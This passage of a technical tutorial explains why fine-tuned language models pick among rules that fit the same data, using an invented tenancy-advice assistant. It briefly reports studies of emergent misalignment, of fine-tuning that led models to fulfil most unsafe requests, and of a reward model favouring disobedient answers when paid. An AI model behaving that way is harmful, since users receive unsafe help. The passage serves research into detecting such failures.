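| Format: one question, one answer | Treat each message as a new question, or as part of a conversation | A tenant adds that she is in fact a lodger | Medium |
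| Language: English | Answer in English, or in the user's language | A tenant in Leeds writes in Polish | Medium |
| System prompt: always the same | Keep the charity's habits under any prompt, or only under this one | The same question arrives under a partner's prompt | Low until a partner uses the model |
| Purpose: help with the writer's own case | Give personal advice, or do whatever the message asks | A student wants a summary of deposit rules | Low |

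"Nearly always" in the user row means that the archive contains some landlords, and the advisers' answers to them may already rule out one of the two rules.

Time ranks above place because a wrong choice about time affects more people. If one message in five concerns a rule that has since changed, and one in 2,000 comes from Ontario, it affects 400 times as many users. The expected harm from a row is the share of messages it affects, multiplied by the harm of each wrong answer and by the probability that the model follows the wrong rule. The audit gives rough values for the share and the harm, but the probability has to come from a forecast.

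### "Grue" and the limits of the list

No list of open attributes can be complete. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a set date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the same observations, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined later.

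Goodman argued that whether a definition needs to mention a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is contrived. "Bleen" applies to things examined before the date if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's solution was that people rely on words with a long record of use in earlier predictions, a property he called entrenchment.

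The charity's archive has the same problem. The rule "Apply English law to messages sent before 2030 and Scots law to later ones" fits every example. So does a rule that switches in 2031, or one that switches when a message is longer than any in the archive. More data would eliminate some of these rules but leave infinitely many others, since any finite archive has a latest date and a longest message.

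The list therefore has to rest on judgement about which differences matter to users and which rules a model might learn. Pretraining may make familiar distinctions easier for a model to extend than strange ones, much as entrenchment does for people. Some rules that change with a date are still worth considering, since the cutoff years in the models of Barzdukas and colleagues survived reinforcement learning.

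People also tend to overlook whatever is constant in their own lives. An adviser who has only worked in England may never think to list the country, but a Canadian colleague would probably notice the omission. It helps if several people with different backgrounds write their lists separately. If the lists hardly overlap, each one is probably missing many attributes.

### Previewing the choice in a prompt

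Research on forecasting which rule a model will learn is new. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) left open how to predict the effect they describe in *Emergent Misalignment*. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* asks more generally which of several policies with similar loss a model tends to learn by default. It proposes collecting many tests that each pair a narrow kind of training with a trait to measure afterward. Such a collection would at least show how often models learn each kind of rule.

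The easiest forecast requires no training. A developer puts some of the training examples into the original model's prompt, adds one of the separating inputs from the audit, and reads the answer.

To measure a model's preference between two rules, h₁ and h₂, Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted both, then tested them on 1,200 inputs where the rules disagreed. The accuracy on h₁ is the share of these inputs on which the model's answer matches h₁. Because there are only two possible labels, the accuracies on h₁ and h₂ add up to 1, and 0.5 means no preference. For the tenancy assistant, the developer would also have to count answers that match neither rule, such as those that mix English and Ontario law.

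The GPT-3 models had a strong bias toward labelling reviews by sentiment rather than by features such as length. On comments labelled as toxic or harmless, they had no clear bias. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions relied on the meaning. A preview therefore has to use the exact model that the developer will fine-tune.

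Forecasting the outcome by putting the training examples in a prompt can mislead, because a model can generalise differently when it is fine-tuned on the same examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two in Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described fictional celebrities, giving the name before the description, such as "Daphne Barrington" before the film she directed. The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always preferred other names that had come after a description in training.

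The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, which Lampinen and colleagues built from made-up words for animals, objects and their properties. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals in this case, perhaps because other training facts supported the same conclusions. When the data gave only one fact about a category, using the prompt was hardly better than fine-tuning.

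A preview that puts training examples in a prompt can also miss effects that fine-tuning produces. It would have missed what fine-tuning achieved with the coded cities of Treutlein and colleagues. In some experiments, emergent misalignment appeared after fine-tuning but not when the same kind of examples were given in a prompt.

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022) suggests that there is no simple correction for the difference between a preview and the result of fine-tuning. Transformers trained on controlled stimuli mostly applied general rules to what they had learned in their weights, but compared new cases directly with the examples when these were in the prompt. Transformers pretrained on natural language were much more likely to apply general rules to examples in the prompt too, especially the larger ones. The difference may therefore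 change from one model to the next.

A preview in which the model gives the Ontario tenant English law would be a useful warning to the charity, but seeing it give her Ontario law would be less reassuring, because training can change that behavior. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, Qwen followed the Spanish language tag before training and stopped following it afterward.

### Likely text and smaller models

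*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is an early work on forecasting that used reward models, which judge other models' responses. The researchers fine-tuned reward models to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better. They trained the models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, in 69 combinations.

In some of the combinations, the two kinds of instruction were simply very different. After training on Python programming, a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Other combinations separated compatible rules, and the model did much worse on these. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, it preferred plainly disobedient responses when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to judge features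 that usually accompany good responses, rather than whether a response follows the instruction.

The outcome could be partly forecast without fine-tuning. The original model can calculate which of two responses is more probable as text. Across the combinations, the accuracy of choosing the more probable response had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of the fine-tuned reward model. The reward model chose the more probable response 70% of the time and the correct response 66% of the time, so "prefers the likelier text" described it slightly better than "prefers the response that follows the instruction".

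The reason is unclear. In training, the more likely response was usually the better one, so the reward model could have learned to use likelihood as a cue. But how well this cue worked in training correlated only weakly (0.2) with how much the two methods' later errors overlapped.

The charity could make the same comparison for the Ontario tenant's question by checking whether the original model gives more probability to an answer under English law or to one under Ontario law. The analogy is loose because reward models choose between responses instead of writing them, and Clymer and colleagues warn that their findings may not transfer to models that write responses. The charity could also measure the system prompt's distance from the default persona before training, using Zhao and colleagues' method, but this helps forecast how widely a habit will spread, not which rule the model will adopt.

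Another option is to fine-tune a smaller model first. Across the 69 combinations, the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter reward model correlated with that of smaller ones:

| Smaller model | Correlation with LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.90 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.95 |

This forecast can be made before the large model is trained, but it requires a full training run on the small one. The models compared were all within about a factor of ten of each other in size, and the researchers don't know how far the pattern extends. A high correlation over many tests can also hide errors in a particular case. Larger reward models did better on the tests with distant subjects, but on average no better on the tests that separated compatible rules. Xu and colleagues saw less transfer in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones, so a trial on a small model might make the tenancy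 assistant look safer than it is.

### Training a model to forecast itself

If an ordinary preview imitates fine-tuning badly, one could train a model to give better previews. Researchers have tried this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune separate copies of a model on many narrow datasets, and record how each copy answers questions from the other datasets.
2. Show the original model a few examples from one dataset and a question from another, and train it to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave.
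3. Use the resulting forecaster on examples from a new dataset, without fine-tuning a copy on it.

In the first test, the datasets gave slightly evil advice in 100 areas such as careers and finance. The researchers trained the forecaster on 50 of them and tested it on the other 50. Another model rated the forecast answers and the real ones from 0 to 100 for evilness. A forecaster with 4 billion parameters predicted these ratings better than an ordinary preview did, but one with 0.5 billion parameters did not beat simple baselines.

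This was an easy test, because anyone who has heard of emergent misalignment would expect bad advice to spread from one area to another. A forecaster also did well on datasets about personal preferences, where, for example, dreaming of being an artist was linked to handling stress through creative activities. People could have guessed many of these links too.

The forecaster did less well in an example involving the old German names of cities that now belong to Poland or Russia. When asked which country suffers most from aggression, a model fine-tuned to give these names answered Poland, but the forecaster had predicted Belgium. The researchers also tried to reproduce generalisation that people could not have predicted. They failed with models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they could not test the method on the cases where a forecast would help most.

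The forecast comes before any training on the new dataset, but it requires fine-tuning dozens of copies of the model on other datasets first, which would be hard for a small charity to justify.

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning models to predict a bias in their own answers made their predictions far more accurate, but it also changed the bias. On a test of discrimination, self-reports became more accurate partly because the models' behaviour had become more typical of models in general. Predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models also improved. Because a model trained to forecast may no longer behave like the original, a developer should use a separate copy as the forecaster and fine-tune the original.

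### Forecasting from behaviour in the training domain

Other methods need measurements from a model that has had at least some of the training. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combines a description of the dataset with a short trial run to predict how well full fine-tuning will perform, so that developers can cancel unpromising runs. This prediction doesn't show which compatible rule the model will learn, because those rules perform equally well on data like the training set. The statistical model of Zhang and colleagues uses activations from before fine-tuning, but they had to fit it to scores from a fine-tuned model. It can help estimate that model's scores on other questions, but only after the model has been trained.

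Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact relation for traits such as giving unsafe advice. Let p_in be the share of responses that show the trait in the domain of the training data, and p_out the share in some other domain. Then, approximately,

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_in).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies below z. Its inverse, the probit, converts a share back into a position on the curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that a rise from 97.7% to 99.9% counts as much as one from 50% to 84%. The slope β gives the change in the other domain for each step in the training domain, and α sets the overall level. With the invented values α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, the formula gives:

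| Trait in the training domain | Forecast for the other domain |
|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 77% |

The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon Mamba families. Falcon Mamba isn't a transformer, so the pattern isn't limited to transformers. They trained the models to give unsafe advice or to agree excessively with users, then tested them on other subjects. Each pair of domains had its own line, which was largely the same across models. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation between runs (R² = 0.97). R² was at least 0.9 in all 14 domain pairs of the main comparison.

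These fits probably make forecasting look easier than it is. The learning rates spanned six orders of magnitude, so some runs learned hardly anything and others a great deal, which tends to raise R². In a harder test, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for excessive agreement but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, predicting the fifth model's own average every time would have been more accurate than using the line.

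OLMo was an exception, with a slope of 0.16 for spread from extreme sports training to medical advice, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or number of training steps mostly moved a model along its line, so these changes reduced the spread of a trait mainly by making the model learn it less well. Restricting training to certain layers could change the slope.

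The line also depends on the judging method. For the same responses about medicine and home repairs, the main method classified 25.4% as unsafe and a stricter one only 4.3%. The relation stayed roughly linear under both, but a developer can't combine a line from one method with rates from another.

To use the formula, a developer needs estimates of α and β and the new model's rate in the training domain. The estimates come from earlier runs on the same pair of domains. Those runs can be of other models, so the developer can fit the line before training starts. The developer can measure the new model's rate only after it has had some training.

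The charity would learn very little about its tenancy assistant from that rate. The original model probably applies English law to nearly all questions from Manchester already, and the fine-tuned model will do the same whichever rule it has learned. Xu and colleagues found transfer with behaviours of this kind, which they could not have detected from the rate in training. The formula is better suited to training that adds a new trait than to training that repeats what a model already does. To find out which law the fine-tuned assistant will apply to the Ontario tenant, the charity would have to ask it her question.

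## Testing a trained model for choices the data did not make

Test questions set aside from the charity's archive can't show how its assistant will treat the Ontario tenant, because they all come from England. Taking test questions from live use would help very little. If one message in 2,000 comes from Ontario, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 61% chance of containing none. An assistant that got every Ontario question wrong would lose only 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy. To detect the problem, the charity needs a stress test, an evaluation designed to distinguish between rules that score about the same on ordinary held-out data.

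### Three kinds of stress test

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes three kinds:

- A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some attribute and compares the scores of the parts. The charity could compare answers to tenants with answers to the few landlords in its archive. It could not compare countries, because the archive contains only one.
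- A shifted test uses inputs from a different source, or ordinary inputs altered in some systematic way, such as photographs with artificial snow. Questions from Ontario tenants would make a shifted test. A low score would show that something had gone wrong but not what, since these questions may also differ from the English ones in length or subject.
- A contrastive test changes one feature of an input and compares the two outputs. The charity could replace "Manchester" with "Toronto" in a question and leave the rest alone. If the assistant still applies English law, it is ignoring the stated place.

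The contrastive test is the most informative about a single open attribute, but someone has to think of the attribute first.

### Retraining with a harmless change

A stress test on one model shows what that model does. It can't show whether another run of the same training would have produced a model that does something else. D'Amour and colleagues therefore used a protocol with three steps:

1. Train several copies of the model, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed.
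2. Confirm that the copies do almost equally well on ordinary held-out data.
3. Compare the copies on the stress tests.

The second step is necessary because a seed can also affect how well a model learns its task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports how much accuracy varied over five seeds. The standard deviation was about 4.3 percentage points (a variance of 18.22) on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, and about 0.3 points (a variance of 0.07) on QQP, a much larger test of whether two questions mean the same thing. If copies differ by several points on the ordinary task, a difference on a stress test may only mean that some of them learned the task less well.

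D'Amour and colleagues then checked three properties of the spread in scores on a stress test. They compared its size with the spread on ordinary data. They calculated the rank correlation between the copies' stress-test and ordinary scores, because a strong correlation suggests that the copies were not really equal. They also looked for signs that the copies differed systematically and not just by chance.

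Accuracy varies more by chance when a group is small. Ten copies of a classifier for skin conditions varied more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. To see how much variation group size alone could produce, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels many times. Shuffled groups the size of skin type II often varied as much as the real group (p = 0.29). Shuffled groups the size of type IV seldom did (p = 0.03), so the copies' accuracy probably did vary more on that skin type. The researchers call these results exploratory.

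Differences between copies of a model trained with different seeds are good evidence that the training left something open, but a lack of differences is only weak evidence that it didn't, because changing the seed reaches only some of the models in F*, the set of equally good ones.

### Epidemics, eye pressure and photographs

The experiments behind this protocol date from 2020 and mostly used models that are small by current standards. The simplest is a simulated epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

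dI/dt = β·I·S/N − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate, D the average number of days a person stays infectious, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, and N the population. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I.

Infections grow exponentially, and the early data fix only the growth rate β − 1/D. S/N has the same role here as the constant x₂ in the regression. Once S begins to fall, pairs of β and D with the same growth rate lead to very different epidemics. Two invented pairs illustrate this:

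| D | β | Early growth rate per day | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 10 days | 0.35 | 0.25 | 36% |

In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, two models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the value of D at which gradient descent started. The equations were correct, since the researchers had used them to generate the data. Epidemiologists avoid this problem by using evidence other than case counts, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

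The genetic experiment used real data from mainly British volunteers. The researchers built 1,000 predictors of the pressure inside the eye from the volunteers' genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a predictor needs only one from each cluster, and the choice makes little difference to its accuracy in the population that supplied the data. The 1,000 predictors differed only in which variants they used from the clusters. They performed about equally well on new British data, but their performance varied far more on data from non-British volunteers. The rank correlation between performance on the British and non-British data was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20), so the British results were almost no use for choosing a predictor for non-British people. A standard tool for picking variants did slightly better than random choice on the British data and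 no better on the non-British data.

For images, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, from a single pretrained version. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images (ImageNet) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
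| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. But their average accuracy also fell by 56 points, and comparing the copies with each other would not reveal this drop because they all shared it.

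The ResNet-50 copies had nearly identical scores on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different answers to 51% of its images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. A developer should therefore compare the copies' individual answers as well as their scores.

In a further experiment, researchers pretrained five copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and fine-tuned each of them 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they varied much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other. Most developers today start from a single pretrained model that they can't afford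 to train again, so they see only part of this variation when they change the fine-tuning seed.

### Repeated seeds in fine-tuned chat models

Few studies repeat fine-tuning with several seeds, mainly because of the cost. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues did so in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained each on two harmless datasets of general instructions, with five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each trained model fulfilled. The training data contained no safety-related questions, so the data left open how the model should respond to such requests.

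Every combination became substantially more harmful than the original model, but how much more depended partly on the seed. In the most extreme case, the five copies of Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers, but if all five copies had been equally harmful, this randomness would typically have spread their scores over no more than about five points.

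Fraser and colleagues also tested a single model five times without retraining it. The scores varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Anyone comparing seeds should therefore first measure how much one copy's score changes when the test is repeated.

The most useful comparison in the study changed the training answers rather than the seed. The researchers had the Llama model answer the training questions itself and then trained it on its own answers. The resulting model was much less harmful than the one trained on human-written answers, which suggests that the content or format of those answers caused most of the damage, not the mechanics of fine-tuning. Training more copies on the human-written answers could not have separated these two causes.

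Other effects that are stable across seeds also depend on which model is trained. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed several behaviours, including the tendency to stop after being told of a mistake. In one comparison, this measure rose by 12.5, 11.5 and 11.1 in three runs of a Llama model that differed only in their seed, but the same training raised it by only 1.9 in Qwen3-8B. With the Llama runs alone, the effect would have looked like a property of the data.

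A developer can therefore learn more by also varying the starting model. In Anthropic's cheese experiment, models showed different values after identical fine-tuning because they had first been trained on different documents, and the difference remained when results were averaged over four seeds. A developer can also start from intermediate versions saved during pretraining, if the model's maker publishes them. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* compared such versions and found that the way a model generalises can switch abruptly from one to the next while its ordinary scores keep improving.

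### A test for the tenancy assistant

Suppose the charity wants to know how its assistant depends on the user's place. It writes 200 questions on which English and Ontario law disagree, and puts each into three versions:

| Version | Example | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Place stated | I rent in Manchester. Can my landlord take a deposit against damage? | English law |
| Place changed alone | I rent in Toronto. Can my landlord take a deposit against damage? | Ontario law |
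| Place unstated | Can my landlord take a deposit against damage? | Ask where the user rents |

When the charity changes the city in a question, it should also change any other clues to the country. If the question still mentions an amount in pounds, for example, English law is a defensible answer. The charity should also reword some of the Toronto questions, since models can carry over trained behaviour more readily when a test prompt is nearly identical to a training prompt. Scoring is fairly easy because the charity only has to identify which country's law an answer applies, not check every detail.

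The charity then fine-tunes five copies of the assistant with different seeds. All five do equally well on held-out English questions. The table shows two invented sets of results for the Toronto questions.

| | Share of answers under English law, by copy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies disagree | 10, 15, 60, 80, 85% | 50% | 36 points |
| Copies agree | 78, 79, 80, 81, 82% | 80% | 1.6 points |

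When the copies disagree, the mean of 50% describes none of them. The training data did not determine which rule a copy learned, so the rule depended on the seed. A charity that had trained only one copy could therefore have concluded either that the assistant handled Ontario well or that it handled it badly.

When the copies agree, they differ by no more than chance would produce with 200 questions, but every copy still gives Ontario tenants the wrong law about four times in five. The charity can detect this stable default only by comparing the answers with the ones it wants. Asking the original model the same questions would help to locate the cause. If the original applies English law to 5% of them, fine-tuning introduced the default, but if the figure is 80%, the charity inherited most of it.

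How the charity summarises the five results also matters, because a majority vote alone would give the same verdict, English law, for both rows of the table. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, trained with three seeds and reported the standard deviation as well as a majority vote on the direction of each bias.

Five copies are also too few to rule out a less common outcome. If one training run in five produces an assistant that ignores the user's place, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five copies will do so. The charity would need 14 copies to bring that chance below 5%.

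If the copies disagree, the charity might keep the one that applies English law to only 10% of the Toronto questions. That is reasonable if the charity also checks that copy on new questions. But the copy that does best with Ontario could still be the worst at advising landlords, because doing well on one open attribute is little evidence of doing well on the others. In a BERT experiment on sentence inference, D'Amour and colleagues found that a copy's results on one stress test were usually a poor guide to its results on another.

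### Asking one model many times

Asking one copy of a model the same question ten times takes far less compute than training five copies, and it can show how consistent the model's choices are. An assistant that applies English law in 80% of cases might do so every time for 160 of the 200 questions, or four times out of five for each question. Asking each question ten times would show which. But varied answers don't reliably show that the training data left something open, nor do identical answers reliably show that the data left nothing open.

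Several programming tools detect ambiguous descriptions by comparing programs that a model writes. They ask the model for several programs from one description, run them on test inputs and group those that always give the same outputs. If there is more than one group, the tool treats the description as ambiguous and may ask the user a question. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the assumption behind these tools with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B.

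One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. The researchers use the term semantic collapse for cases where all k sampled programs behave identically on the tests. Collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't, but nobody can tell which from the samples alone.

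The researchers used three measures:

- Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests.
- Inconsistency is the chance that a random test input distinguishes two random programs from the sample.
- The collapse rate is the share of tasks for which all k programs fall into one group.

The main test used 378 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, with descriptions rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Across the benchmarks, underspecified descriptions made answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, so the assumption holds as a general tendency, but it often fails for individual tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of rewriting, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the rewritten MBPP tasks collapsed with ten samples, and between 23.8% and 61.6% collapsed with 25.

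Detrimental collapse affected 10–16% of the original MBPP tasks and 23–55% of the rewritten ones. The upper end of the second range is high partly because some rewritten descriptions are contradictory, and the original tests accept only one of the conflicting readings. GPT-4.1-mini's rates were 23.0% for ambiguous descriptions, 32.3% for incomplete ones and 49.7% for contradictory ones.

Some detrimental collapse has causes other than missing information. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, models collapsed on a wrong answer in 18–32% of the original tasks, and removing information from the descriptions hardly changed the rate. The models were probably making the same mistake every time. This result still undermines using agreement as a sign of correctness, but it is weaker evidence about how models fill gaps.

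Ten identical answers are weak evidence that a model would never choose another reading. By the formula for missing a rare value in a dataset, (1 − p)ⁿ, they rule out only alternative readings with a combined probability above 26%, at a 5% risk of error. Ruling out those above 1% takes about 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for one run through the MBPP tasks with Claude, compared with $13 for ten samples. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, costs nothing but helps only modestly. On the original MBPP tasks, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3%.

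The researchers also simulated a tool that asks a clarifying question whenever the sampled programs disagree, with a second model playing a user who knows the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below its rate with the original descriptions. The tool never asked a question when all the programs shared a wrong reading, and when it did ask, it could ask only about differences among them. If two programs were both based on a misreading of the task and differed only in how they handled an empty list, the tool would ask about empty lists.

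The tenancy assistant could fail in the same way with a tenant who gives no clue about where she lives. If it has learned to apply English law, it may do so in all ten answers, and its advice would look consistent to the charity. These results concern gaps in prompts to models not fine-tuned for the purpose, but fine-tuning on answers that never ask where the user lives could plausibly make such collapse more common.

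### Reading missing information from activations

A model's activations may indicate that information is missing even when the model answers without expressing doubt. Researchers look for such signals with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations without changing the model. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. Each probe used the activations of one layer at the end of the prompt to estimate whether the question was answerable.

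The questions came from six datasets. Two contained maths problems, some lacking a necessary quantity, and two contained questions about a passage that might not include the answer. The last two contained questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

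Tested on questions from the dataset that had trained them, the probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Transfer to other datasets was less even:

| Training data → test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One maths dataset → the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage dataset → the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths ↔ the passage dataset SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Questions nobody can answer (SelfAware) → the maths dataset SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

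The ranges cover different models and, within a row, different directions of transfer. A score of 0.38 is worse than guessing, because the probe tends to rank the questions the wrong way round.

Some of the probes' high scores may reflect differences in wording. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.94 on each dataset of questions nobody can answer, where the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources. In one maths dataset and one passage dataset, the answerable and unanswerable versions were almost identical and the word counter scored below chance, so the probes for those datasets must have detected something beyond vocabulary.

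Conversations were harder for the probes than single questions. In 423 test conversations, the user revealed one requirement per message, and the probe had to detect when the model had enough information. Probes trained on single questions scored between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested, at the layers where they had worked best. In most conversations, they would have classified the information as sufficient one or two messages too early. Probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93, but a message's relative position in the conversation predicted the answer just as well. Among messages at the same position, the probes did no better than a word counter.

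The researchers then used a probe trained on conversations to determine when the model should ask a clarifying question. The table gives the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76 | 60 | 51 | 81 |
| Probe decides when to ask | 69 | 68 | 58 | 85 |
| True labels decide when to ask | 72 | 68 | 66 | 86 |
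| Recap of the user's messages before the answer | 84 | 83 | 63 | 86 |

Kamiński and colleagues conclude that how models use the clarifications they receive is a larger problem than detecting missing information. Between 74% and 88% of the probe's interventions came when information was missing, and replacing the probe with the true labels added at most eight points. For Qwen, even perfectly timed questions did worse than no intervention. On single questions, the probe improved on the unaided models, but a one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when unsure worked better. The researchers do not recommend using their probes as a safeguard.

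For the charity, a probe might flag messages that give no clue to the user's location, though nobody has tested whether a missing jurisdiction produces the same signal as a missing number in a maths problem. The probe would be less useful for the tenant who mentions her hearing at the Landlord and Tenant Board. Her message contains everything the assistant needs, so a probe that works correctly would not flag it, even if the assistant gave her English law.

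## Supplying the missing information in the data and in the prompt

If tests show that the tenancy assistant answers Ontario tenants using English law, the charity can add training examples for which the rules that fit the existing data give different answers. Alternatively, it can leave the model unchanged and either state the user's location in the prompt or have the assistant ask for it.

### Examples that separate the rules

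A Bayesian reasoner is choosing between the intended rule, "apply the law of the user's place", and "always apply English law", starting with odds of 1:4 on the intended rule. The charity then adds a question from Ontario with an answer under Ontario law. If, allowing for occasional mistakes by advisers, this answer is nine times as likely under the intended rule as under the other one, each such example multiplies the odds by nine.

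| Examples added | Odds on the intended rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:4 | 20% |
| 10,000 from England | 1:4 | 20% |
| One from Ontario | 9:4 | 69% |
| Two from Ontario | 81:4, about 20 to 1 | 95% |

Both rules give the same answer to an English question, so an English example multiplies the odds by one, however many the charity collects.

Real training may need far more than two separating examples, partly because there are more than two possible rules. If both new questions mention Toronto, they fit "apply Ontario law when the message contains the word Toronto" as well as they fit the intended rule, so they don't change the relative odds of those two rules. Two answers that one adviser wrote from the same template also provide less evidence than two independent answers.

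In gradient training, two examples among 5,000 add little to the average error, and a large model can memorise them as exceptions without changing its general behaviour. Lovering and colleagues found that a model needs more separating examples when the intended feature is harder to detect than its rival. The charity can find out how many it needs by fine-tuning copies of the model with 25, 50, 100 and 200 separating examples and seeing where errors on its Toronto test stop falling.

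### Choosing the examples

The most informative training examples come in pairs that differ in only one attribute, like the questions in a contrastive test. For example, a pair might contain the same question set in Manchester and in Toronto, so that only the place can explain why the answers differ. If the Toronto questions were also longer than the Manchester ones, a model could learn to choose its answer by the question's length instead.

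When two attributes always occur together, the charity has to break the tie in both directions. With the partner organisation's boilerplate, two of the four combinations are empty:

| | With the boilerplate | Without the boilerplate |
|---|---|---|
| Question from Ontario | In the data, under Ontario law | Missing; needs Ontario law |
| Question from England | Missing; needs English law | In the data, under English law |

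With only the top right cell filled, the model could still follow the rule "apply Ontario law if the tenant is in Ontario or the boilerplate is present". With only the bottom left cell filled, it could still require both conditions before applying Ontario law.

The number of combinations grows quickly with more attributes. The charity's audit listed seven, which gives 128 combinations if each has two values. A standard design from experimental statistics needs only eight of these to include all four combinations of values for every pair of attributes. Some attributes in that design still depend on two others jointly, but a model is less likely to learn such a complicated rule.

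The added questions should also come from several places outside England. If they all come from Ontario, the rule "Ontario law for Ontario, English law for everywhere else" fits the data. In the experiments with language tags, a model kept following the tag when the tag's values in training had called for clearly different answers. The charity could therefore add Scotland and New South Wales to the training set and keep British Columbia for testing.

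Finally, the data need cases in which the right response is to ask. These cases need their own contrasts, or the assistant may learn to ask too often:

| Message | Wanted response |
|---|---|
| Can my landlord take a deposit against damage? | Ask where the user rents |
| I have a hearing at the Landlord and Tenant Board. Can my landlord take a deposit against damage? | Answer under Ontario law |
| How do I word a polite email to my landlord about a dripping tap? | Answer without asking |

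Without the third kind, "ask whenever the message gives no clue to the place" would fit every example.

### Training rivals and choosing between them

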